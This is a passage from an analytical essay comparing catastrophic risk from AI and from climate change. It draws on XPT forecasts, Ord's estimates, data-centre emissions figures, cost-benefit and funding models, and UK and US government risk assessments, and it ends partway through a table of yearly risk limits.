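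The last-cause rule is tidy, but it makes AI look more than four times as important as climate change, although removing either would prevent almost the same number of wars. Tables that list catastrophes by their immediate cause tend to understate slow dangers in this way. The relevant number for deciding what to prevent is how much the risk would fall if each danger were removed.

### The gap in the XPT totals

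Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability of catastrophe from all causes separately, so readers can compare that estimate with the sum of the individual risks. The table uses the superforecasters' medians for 2100, as reported by Hadshar.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
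| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Stated total | 9.05% | 1% |
| Gap | 1.07 points | 0.53 points |

The gap is probably too large to be the missing climate forecast. If it were, about half of all climate catastrophes would end with fewer than 5,000 people alive, compared with 18 percent of AI catastrophes, and hardly anyone who studies warming believes the climate share is that high.

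The timing does not fit either. Without pathogens, for which there are no earlier forecasts, the extinction gap is 0.26 points by 2050 and 0.54 points by 2100, so about half of it falls before 2050. If the hazard rate from warming rose in a straight line from zero in 2022, only about 13 percent of the risk through 2100 would fall before 2050.

Other dangers could account for some of the gap. In Ord's table, most of the risk that the XPT did not list comes from unforeseen dangers created by people (1 in 30) and from a group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias (1 in 50). Climate change makes up less than 2 percent of the unlisted risk. If the superforecasters divided their extinction gap in the same proportions, climate change would get about 0.01 of the 0.53 percentage points.

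There may also be no missing danger, because the medians for separate dangers need not add up to the median total. If three forecasters each give 3 percent to a different danger and 0.1 percent to each of the other two, each forecaster's total is about 3.2 percent. The median for every danger is 0.1 percent, however, and those medians add up to only 0.3 percent. That leaves a gap of 2.9 points even though the forecasters have counted every danger they believe in. The effect disappears if the forecasters rank in the same order of worry on every danger, because the same middle forecaster then supplies every median. XPT participants who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others, so this effect may explain only part of the XPT gap.

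Any double counting among the listed causes hides part of whatever risk they leave out. XPT teams named nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. One team thought AI was making nuclear war more likely, while another replied that it might also make a first strike less likely. A participant could reasonably have counted an AI-triggered nuclear war under both AI and nuclear weapons. If half a percentage point of the 2.13 percent for AI also appears under nuclear weapons or pathogens, the listed causes add up to about 7.5 percent without the overlap, and the gap for catastrophe grows from 1.07 to about 1.6 points.

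These problems make the gap nearly useless as an estimate of climate risk. A future tournament could produce a better estimate if each participant estimated the total risk, and then what that risk would be if warming stopped tomorrow.

### How climate change could raise the AI risk

Ord suggested that the ordinary strain of climate change on governments and international institutions might raise the risk from AI or engineered pandemics by about a tenth. He estimates those two risks at 10 and 3.3 percent. If those estimates already include the effect of this strain, removing it would lower them by about 0.9 and 0.3 percentage points. The total reduction of 1.2 points is 12 times his 0.1 percent estimate of the direct risk from climate change, and slightly above 1 percent, the top of his rough range for climate change as a risk factor.

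He was much less impressed by "double catastrophes", in which one disaster leaves people unable to survive another. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance will both happen only once in 10,000 times. Even a strong interaction may add little. In one of his examples, there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which then makes some other risk ten times as large. Applied to his natural pandemic risk of 1 in 10,000, that adds

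0.05 × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.000045, or 0.0045 percent.

A tenfold increase in a tiny risk, in the unlikely event of extreme warming, therefore adds about 1/200 as much risk as a 10 percent increase in the AI risk under ordinary warming. The size of the risk being multiplied matters most. If the AI risk is negligible, climate change adds almost nothing this way.

The calculation is less reassuring when one disaster helps to cause the other. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war might then stop the spraying. The warming that the particles had masked would return quickly, when people were least able to adapt. Baum expects much of the climate danger to come from interactions between systems, and notes that Ord mentions such a contributing role but does not analyse it in detail. Ord said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre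 for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely for this kind of reason.

How much climate change adds to AI risk also depends on when advanced AI arrives. If superhuman AI researchers arrive by 2028, the planet will have warmed by less than 0.1°C since 2025, and climate stress will have had little time to make governments worse at handling them, whereas by 2080 it will have had decades. Ord's increase of a tenth is therefore too high for someone who expects most of the AI risk within a few years, unless the political strain from climate change is already considerable.

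Climate damage could temporarily lower the AI risk. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and data centres now depend on outside investors. A climate-driven recession could cut off that money and delay advanced AI. But a delay reduces the risk in the long run only if people use the time to make AI safer, and a recession might also shrink safety budgets.

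### What AI does to emissions now

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has the most detailed figures on data centres' electricity use. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Though large for one industry, this increase is small compared with the growth in the world's total consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) projects will rise by 2,100 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2027 alone.

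Efficiency gains have not stopped AI's electricity use from growing. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, which implies that the amount of work grew roughly fifteenfold. Some of that growth comes from heavier tasks, such as generating a video or running an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

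AI can also cut emissions, for instance by helping grids use more renewable power or by detecting methane leaks. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes an IEA estimate that wide use of existing applications would save the equivalent of about 5 percent of energy-related emissions in 2035. OGN News' *Digital Transformation* puts the saving at 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IEA's *AI and climate change* warns that nothing now under way ensures such wide use, and that the benefit could be marginal. Energy companies surveyed by the agency reported a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle.

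The table shows how much warming these figures would cause if each yearly amount continued from 2035 to 2100 and every 1,000 billion tonnes added 0.45°C.

| Effect of AI | Billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2035 | Effect on warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, main projection | +0.35 | +0.01°C |
| Data centres, rapid adoption | +0.5 | +0.015°C |
| Extra economic growth | +0.3 to +1.1 | +0.01 to +0.03°C |
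| Wide use of existing applications | −1.4 | −0.04°C |

The figure for rapid adoption comes from an article by IEA analysts in RiEnergia. The growth row uses the agency's estimate that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, and applies the same percentages to emissions. That probably overstates the effect, since most of the growth would be in rich countries' service industries.

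Commentators usually compare AI's possible emissions savings with the emissions from data centres, and on that comparison AI lowers emissions overall. If the growth effect is also counted, then under the main projection for data centres AI could reduce emissions by about 0.75 billion tonnes a year or slightly increase them. The reduction would require an adoption effort that has not happened.

Either way, the effect is a few hundredths of a degree. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's latest outlook puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, compared with roughly 2.6°C in the UN's September report. The difference between these two respected projections is several times larger than any effect in the table, so present-day AI gives little reason to change a climate forecast.

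### A climate forecast for a world with advanced AI

Advanced AI could matter far more. At the current rate, warming will reach about 1.8°C in 2040. If AI transforms the economy by then, most of the emissions that determine the temperature in 2100 will come from an economy very different from today's. A rough calculation, counting only carbon dioxide, shows the range:

- If emissions stay at 40 billion tonnes a year, warming reaches about 2.9°C by 2100.
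- If AI makes clean energy so cheap that emissions fall steadily to zero by 2060, it stops at about 2.0°C.
- If an AI-driven boom doubles emissions to 80 billion tonnes, it reaches about 3.9°C.

AI could also change how many people die at a given level of warming. AI tools already help operators spot failing grid equipment before it causes a blackout, but AI also makes cyberattacks on the grid easier. A government with better forecasts and more money could protect people from heat and hunger, but one that had lost tax revenue and public trust during the AI transformation might fail to do so at 2°C of warming.

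A forecast of climate catastrophe by 2100 is therefore an average over different outcomes for AI, whether or not the forecaster thinks about them. **The numbers below are again invented.**

| What happens by 2040 | Chance | Climate catastrophe by 2100 in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up clean energy and adaptation | 40% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| AI raises energy use and weakens institutions | 20% | 3% | 0.60% |
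| AI does not transform the economy | 30% | 1% | 0.30% |
| AI causes human extinction | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The total is 0.98 percent, almost the same as the 1 percent for a world that AI does not transform. A forecaster who ignored AI would get nearly the right answer, but only because AI's good and bad effects happen to cancel out. If the chances in the first two rows were swapped, the total would rise to about 1.5 percent.

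The zero in the last row means that if AI caused human extinction in 2040, nobody would be left to die in a famine in 2080. This lowers the climate forecast without making the climate any safer. The zero applies only to extinction. If an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would still face warming, probably with weaker governments, and their climate risk might well be higher than 1 percent.

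In the second row, AI comes first and the heat last. Under the last-cause rule, the whole 0.6 percent would count as climate risk, although the risk in that row would be only a third as high if AI had not transformed the economy.

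## From probabilities to spending

A large risk can be one that nobody knows how to reduce, and a small one can be cheap to halve. Anyone deciding where the next dollar should go needs to know the marginal risk reduction, the fall in probability that the dollar buys, as well as the size of the risk:

value per dollar = fall in probability × loss avoided ÷ cost.

Take Ord's figures of 10 percent for AI and 0.1 percent for climate change, and assume that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work removes one ten-thousandth of the AI risk. The probability of catastrophe falls by

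0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, or 0.001 percentage points.

To do as well, $1 billion of climate work must remove one hundredth of the climate risk, since 0.001 × 0.01 is also 0.00001. Climate work does better only if it is more than 100 times as tractable, meaning that a dollar removes more than 100 times as large a share of the risk. The required factor always equals the ratio of the two risks. It drops to about nine if the climate risk also includes the top of Ord's range for indirect effects, and to seven using the Metaculus forecasts of global catastrophe.

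Climate work might well be seven times as tractable. Engineers know that replacing a coal plant with solar panels cuts emissions, and roughly by how much. Nobody knows how a given piece of alignment research changes the chance of an AI takeover, and it could even raise it. The training methods that made chatbots follow instructions also turned them into products people would pay for, which drew more money into the race to develop AI. A factor of 100 is harder to believe, although an analyst who thinks most AI safety work achieves nothing could arrive at that figure.

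### Existing money

Funders often split the formula into three parts, known as importance, tractability and neglectedness:

value per dollar = (value ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in funding) × (percentage increase in funding ÷ dollar).

The middle terms cancel, so this is the same quantity as before. The last part is neglectedness. An extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase for a field that receives $100 million a year, but only 0.01 percent for one that receives $10 billion. To calculate neglectedness, an analyst has to decide which existing spending counts as addressing the problem.

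| Money | Yearly amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Global climate finance, 2023 | $1.9 trillion | Public and private investment in cutting emissions or adapting to warming |
| Climate philanthropy, 2023 | $9.3–15.8 billion | Gifts from foundations and individuals for cutting emissions |
| AI safety philanthropy, 2024 | Roughly $0.1–0.2 billion | Grants to researchers and independent groups, without companies' own safety teams or government institutes |
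| AI capability investment, 2025 | Over $400 billion | Capital spending by the largest technology companies, much of it on data centres |

The first figure comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, and the second from the ClimateWorks Foundation, which makes climate grants. The AI safety figure is the least reliable, because people who tally the grants disagree about what counts as safety. It may also be out of date. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed a combined $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". If even a twentieth of that went to AI resilience, it would be several times the 2024 total.

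If each doubling of a field's funding removes the same share of its risk, a dollar's effect is inversely proportional to the money already there. If all climate finance is counted, the next dollar for AI safety would remove about 13,000 times as large a share of its risk as the next dollar for climate. If only climate philanthropy is counted, the ratio would be about 80. The comparison with philanthropy is fairer. Most climate finance pays for solar farms, electric cars and other things that buyers expect to be worth the price, and the AI equivalent would include whatever companies spend on making their products controllable, which they do not report separately.

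Even a factor of 80 heavily favours spending on AI risk, because it multiplies the ratio of the risks. But the doubling rule can't hold for large sums. A field with a few hundred experienced researchers cannot make good use of ten times the money in a year, whereas a country can order more wind turbines.

### Harm that climate spending prevents anyway

Cutting emissions also prevents deaths that would happen even without a catastrophe. At an illustrative price of $50 a tonne, $1 billion avoids 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that, in a world that warms by 2.4°C, each extra million tonnes causes about 107 deaths from heat by 2100. Avoiding 20 million tonnes would therefore save about 2,100 lives.

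Cleaner air would save more lives. Fossil-fuel particles caused an estimated 10.2 million deaths in 2012, when fossil fuels emitted about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about 290 deaths per million tonnes, or 5,800 for the 20 million tonnes. Other estimates of those deaths are much lower, and protecting a forest cuts emissions without cleaning the air. Taking both figures as they stand, $1 billion saves about 8,000 lives.

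Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If only people alive today count, saving 8,000 lives is as good as lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million. The table gives the share of the AI risk that $1 billion of safety work would have to remove to match it, using the XPT's two medians for extinction from AI by 2100.

| Price of avoiding a tonne | Lives saved by $1 billion | Equal fall in extinction probability | Share of the experts' 3% | Share of the superforecasters' 0.38% |
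|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 8,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,800 |
| $1 | 400,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 76 |

The $1 row reflects what some campaigners may achieve. John Halstead estimated in a 2018 report for Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, that the Clean Air Task Force, an American policy group, had avoided emissions for around $1 a tonne by winning better regulation. No such group could use $1 billion to avoid emissions at that price, though a donor with $1 million might get close to it.

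For someone who accepts the experts' 3 percent, AI safety work meets the threshold in the first row unless it is nearly useless. For someone who accepts 0.38 percent and has found a climate charity as good as the one in the second row, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to remove more than 1 percent of the AI risk to do better, and it is far from obvious that it would. On David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for power-seeking AI, eliminating the risk would save 1,600 lives in expectation, a fifth of what the $50 climate programme saves.

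### How forecasters would divide the money

The XPT's organisers asked participants to divide resources among the risks, once when they joined and again after the tournament. The three questions Hadshar reports concerned an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers with general skills, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes.

Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, with one exception. On the question about the $50 billion, superforecasters put AI first before the tournament, but in their final answers they put nuclear risk first and AI second.

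These same superforecasters rated nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin but thought nuclear risk deserved more in total. The first two questions are about adding to present spending, which favors a neglected field. The third leaves out present spending, so AI loses that advantage. Both groups did give AI a smaller percentage on the third question than on the other two.

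Another explanation is that the superforecasters cared most about extinction, which they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause as nuclear weapons. That would explain the first two answers but not the third, unless they also doubted that AI safety could use billions of dollars well. The answers are also compatible with spreading money widely, because the largest share need not be a majority.

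### What funders do with the probabilities

Few funders publish a probability and base their spending on it. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, came closest. In 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. Hadshar's table lists the fund's estimate of existential risk from AI by 2070 as 5.8 percent, and its lower prize threshold as 1.4 percent. FTX collapsed less than two months after the announcement, so nobody found out how much a new estimate would have changed the fund's grants.

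Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It selects causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but it does not compare all of them on one scale. Under a policy it calls worldview diversification, it reserves money for several different views of what matters most, so that the whole budget doesn't go to causes favored by a view that gives enormous weight to future generations. It has mostly left climate mitigation to others because the field already has so many funders. It does fund work on air quality in South Asia, where much of the pollution comes from burning fuel.

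Its staff do use forecasts of catastrophe in some analyses. Clancy, a research fellow there writing in a personal capacity, estimated in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. He then asked whether engineered pandemics could make faster science a mistake, and treated the XPT as the "gold standard" for estimating the size of that danger.

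Disasters that civilisation survives would cancel the benefits of science only if they raised mortality by about 0.15 percentage points a year, and both groups of forecasters expected far less. The experts' estimate of the annual risk of extinction, however, was about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' forecasts imply that science should not be sped up if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. A funder who applied the same kind of model to AI and climate change would also have to choose between the two groups' forecasts, and the XPT has so far provided little basis for choosing.

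Founders Pledge avoids the comparison by running separate funds for climate change and global catastrophic risks and letting donors choose between them. Within climate change, its researchers favour work that would still help if warming turned out to be severe, because damage rises faster than temperature. They also look for small grants that can redirect much larger sums of public money. This marginal analysis is careful, but it begins after the donor has decided to give to climate change.

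### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies

Governments already have a procedure for deciding how much to spend on saving lives. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. The paper uses Ord's estimates to derive a risk of 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade.

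Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and suppose that these would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill five in every nine people, this reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, about 80 percent of which goes to Americans already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If that larger reduction is valued at the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and discounted by 3 percent a year, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

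The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of the present world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The plan breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves a little room for error. But the estimated reduction is about a twentieth of their initial risk estimate. If the true risk were a tenth of that estimate, the measures would have to eliminate more than half of it to achieve the same reduction.

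Their budget also shows how far spending can depart from the size of a risk. They estimate that AI accounts for more than half of the danger, but of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, at most $10 billion goes to AI and about $300 billion goes to pandemics. Protective equipment, vaccines and a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater have known prices and can absorb large sums, while AI safety research had no comparable list of things to buy.

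Shulman and Thornley do not cover climate change, and comparing their main calculation with American climate policy would need some care. The calculation counts only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people at risk, while the government's estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide under President Biden also included harm to foreigners.

Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis to an appeal to future generations, partly because that appeal would justify extreme sacrifices. If the loss of all future people outweighs everything else, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, however slightly those lowered the risk. Voters would reject that, and a government that tried it would not last. Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much, and that governments could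 add refuges and similar projects to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them.

### Jones on spending against AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of them. Many AI experts think that the risk from AI in the coming decade is at least as large. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

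s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, because American agencies value a life at around $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018,

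so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

Those are cautious values. In Jones's full model, a 1 percent risk arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

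One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, far more than anyone spends on AI safety. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts 1 to 8 percent of GDP at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion.

In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is so small, or money does so little to reduce it, that even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones's approximate formula, with his main values for the other inputs, puts the cut-off at a risk of about 0.33 percent over the decade. The XPT's AI experts gave a 1.1 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 0.4 percent a decade, which is just above the cut-off and leads to a large national programme. The superforecasters' 0.03 percent is about 0.01 percent a decade, far below the cut-off,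 so it leads to no programme at all.

Jones notes that the same framework could apply to climate change. Ord's estimate of 0.1 percent over a century is also about 0.01 percent a decade, which would justify no spending on preventing extinction from climate change. The case for climate policy would then have to rest on preventing ordinary damage and catastrophes short of extinction.

The most doubtful number is the effectiveness of spending. No experiment or historical case shows how spending a year's GDP would affect AI risk, and the first hundred billion dollars might mostly raise researchers' salaries. In a discussion of the paper, Lashkari called it "admirably bold" and stressed the huge uncertainty about its parameters, but did not think missing data was a reason to abandon the question. Jones's wide ranges are a sensible response to that uncertainty, but they cannot correct for it entirely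 because he had to choose the ranges too. In the main simulations, for example, his range for the risk stops at 2 percent.

### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

A government that spent 8 percent of GDP on AI would have less left for everything else, including climate change. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that the usual rule of funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost can therefore fail.

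In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date, and each will halve consumption unless people prevent it. People would give up at most 40 percent of their consumption to prevent one, and 60 percent to prevent both. Preventing each one costs 35 percent. Taken separately, both projects pass, since 40 is more than 35. But once people have paid for the first, they are poorer and mind further sacrifices more. The second is worth only

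(0.60 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 33 percent

of what they have left, and it costs 35 percent. They should prevent exactly one.

Martin and Pindyck then tried rough numbers for seven dangers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. They gave a climate catastrophe a 0.4 percent chance each year, an average loss of 20 percent of consumption, and a permanent prevention cost of 4 percent of consumption. The result depended on η, which measures how strongly people dislike large losses. With η = 2, society would pay 4.8 percent of consumption to prevent the climate catastrophe. That is more than the 4 percent cost, but the best plan still excludes climate change, along with earthquakes. With η = 4, society would pay 18 percent, and the best plan adds climate change and drops bioterrorism and storms.

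In these numbers, bioterrorism is ten times as frequent as climate catastrophe but reduces consumption by only about 3 percent each time. A strong dislike of large losses therefore raises the priority of climate change much more than that of bioterrorism. It should also raise the priority of a rare and severe AI catastrophe, but AI is not among the seven catastrophes and would be hard to add. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of some fraction of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that fraction of consumption. By that rule, the death of a fifth of humanity is already as bad as losing all consumption. They also call their numbers speculative and concede that the chance of a climate catastrophe probably rises over time instead of staying constant.

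The ordinary rule still works for a few projects that are small relative to the economy, so a foundation with $10 million can judge an AI grant and a climate grant separately. A finance ministry considering Jones's programme on top of an energy transition has to judge the two together, because their combined cost is large relative to the economy.

### Thorstad's objection to astronomical values

Many philosophers think preventing extinction is worth far more than any of these calculations allow, because of all the people who might live later. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk weakens this case, although its proponents often cite high risk in support of it.

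A simple version of the argument gives every century of human life a value of 1 and the same extinction risk, *r*. The expected value of the centuries after this one is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

Lowering the risk in this century alone by an amount *d* raises that value by *d* ÷ *r*. If *d* is 0.1 percentage points and the risk is 1 in 1,000 a century, the gain is one century. If the risk is instead 1 in 6, Ord's figure for the total risk, the same reduction gains 0.006 centuries, or about seven months, because something else will probably destroy humanity before long. Even removing this century's risk completely, so that *d* = *r*, gains only one century, however large the risk was.

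Shulman and Thornley's case still holds under this argument, because a century of human life is worth a great deal. But the argument removes the reason for thinking that extinction outweighs everything else by many orders of magnitude. That strengthens the case for climate work, which prevents so much harm short of extinction.

In a second paper, according to a summary of it, Thorstad argues that the usual calculations leave out important quantities and so inflate the value of reducing risk. One mistake, in his view, is to treat a tiny cut in the risk over all time as a modest achievement. To have even a one in a million chance of lasting a million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk below about 1 in 70,000 in every century, which no existing programme could do.

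The usual defence is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that this defence works as long as the hypothesis has some chance of being true. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk falls permanently to one in a million a century, that alone makes the expected future about 10,000 centuries long, compared with about five under a constant risk of 1 in 6. The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the value then depends on a 1 percent estimate that nobody can check. The forecasts of AI catastrophe offer the hypothesis little support, because their yearly rates fall by only a fifth to a half after 2050, and the hypothesis requires a drop of many thousandfold. However, the forecasts stop at 2100, and the drop could come later.

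AI safety may have an advantage over climate work here. If well-aligned AI would help people control every other danger, then aligning AI could itself end the time of perils, which cutting emissions would not do.

Other dangers can also raise the value of climate work, as they do in Martin and Pindyck's model, because people who have lived through one disaster are poorer and another would hurt them more. In Thorstad's model, other dangers lower that value because there may be nobody left to benefit. Expecting an AI catastrophe to leave billions of survivors in a damaged world is therefore a reason to spend more on the climate of 2100, while expecting it to kill everyone is a reason to spend less.

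## How governments and public debate use the comparison

In December 2022, the United States Congress ordered the federal government to study the worst dangers to humanity together. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the work (U.S. Code, *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*). The Act covers threats including severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden severe climate shifts and risks from emerging technologies, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §823*. The word "sudden" fits a collapse of the Atlantic circulation better than decades of steady warming. The first report was due within a year, and another must follow every ten years (PolicyRisk, *Title 6, §823*).

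The original bill in the U.S. Congress called for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. RAND's assessment appeared in October 2024, ten months after the deadline, and gave no probability of catastrophe for either AI or climate change, so the Act has not yet produced a comparison of the two.

The next report is due in December 2033. A ten-year cycle suits asteroids and is tolerable for climate change, where the main estimates change slowly. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that superhuman AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If that forecast is even roughly right, ten years is far too long for AI.

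U.S. lawmakers also wanted plans for the aftermath of a catastrophe. *Senate Report 117-254* describes a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs, followed by a national exercise led by FEMA to test it. Stocks of food and water help after a volcanic winter, a war or a run of failed harvests, so planners can prepare them without knowing which is most likely. These stocks would help much less if people had lost control of the world to AI systems.

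### Britain's two lists

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It has 95 entries and puts the country's risks on a chart. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each risk. They first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then rate the scenario's impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and put its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2 percent, 0.2–1, 1–5, 5–25 or above 25 percent. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is rated 5 for impact, with a likelihood of 5–25 percent.

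The likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. One square of the chart contains heatwaves, three kinds of flooding and a conventional attack on infrastructure. If the attack and a flood were at the same point in their likelihood band, the attack would be about 2.5 times as likely in any one year, although a reader would take them to be equally likely.

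Neither AI nor climate change has its own square on the risk matrix. UK officials class both as chronic risks, which are long-running problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life, and assess them separately in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The July 2025 analysis covers 26 such risks and gives no probabilities, because officials consider probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic, enduring dangers. Instead, they collected evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop and mapped which other risks it could affect.

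Climate change and AI affect the chart indirectly, because departments must show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. Climate change affects the entries for heat and flooding, and AI affects those for cyber attacks. The Environment Agency expects climate change to increase the number of English properties at risk of flooding from 6.3 million to as many as 8 million by 2050. For AI, the chronic analysis covers biased decisions, lost jobs, fraud, an international arms race and help with designing bioweapons, but not a loss of human control. A progress report on resilience (UK Government, 2026) similarly describes AI as a risk to the economy, jobs and social trust.

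Leaving slow damage off a chart of emergencies is reasonable, because it isn't useful to ask whether climate change will "happen" in the next five years. This reason is weaker for an AI catastrophe, which could be as sudden as a cyber attack. The chart could include one, since Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century is about 0.5 percent over five years at a constant yearly rate, which belongs in the second-lowest band. His 0.1 percent for climate change becomes 0.005 percent, which belongs in the lowest band. That band has no lower limit, so it would also include a large asteroid impact. But officials set aside extreme scenarios before they start scoring, and an existential catastrophe is probably one of them.

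### Ranking a risk or setting a limit

Ranking two risks shows which is larger, but not whether either is too large to accept. Governments can judge that by setting a tolerance limit, without comparing the risks. Insurers already use such limits, and the British actuaries want governments to adopt them for the planet. Trust and colleagues think several events should be "well outside risk appetite" for humanity, including warming above 1.5°C, the crossing of tipping points and mass deaths driven by climate change.

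Sandy Trust, the lead author, told Carrier Management that if passing 1.5°C were treated like an insurer's insolvency, people would accept only a 0.5 percent chance of it. Many carbon budgets, the amounts of carbon dioxide that people can still emit under a given temperature goal, give only a 50 percent or two-thirds chance of meeting that goal. The IFoA puts the chance that common net-zero budgets keep warming well below 2°C at 50 percent. Trust concluded that the finance industry accepts a chance of failure 100 times greater than it does for insurance companies.

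That comparison mixes two horizons. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss so bad that it occurs once in 200 years, as Foreign Policy In Focus' *A Conservative Group Offers a Radical Analysis of Climate Change* explains, so the 0.5 percent is the chance of insolvency in *any one year*. The chance that a carbon budget fails covers many decades. Over the 75 years to 2100, an insurer exactly at the limit has a

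1 − 0.995^75 = 31 percent

chance of failing, almost the same as a budget with a two-thirds chance of success. A budget with a 50 percent chance is worse, but only by a factor of about two when converted to a yearly rate.

After the correction, the actuaries' argument still holds in a different form. The limit for the planet should be much stricter than the limit for an insurer, because other insurers can take over a failed insurer's policies but nothing can replace the climate. A limit of 0.5 percent a year looks far too lax. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, offers a stricter model. It regards a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most the public should have to tolerate from a hazard imposed on them, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

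The table lists these limits beside some of the estimates, each converted to a constant yearly rate. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| Yearly chance | Limit or estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 110 | Failure of a carbon budget with a 50% chance of success |
| 1 in 185 | Failure of a carbon budget with a two-thirds chance of success |
| **1 in 200** | **Limit for a European insurer's insolvency** |
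| 1 in 350 | Existential catastrophe from AI, concerned experts in the 2023 collaboration (20% by 2100) |
| 1 in 950 | Existential catastrophe from AI, Ord |
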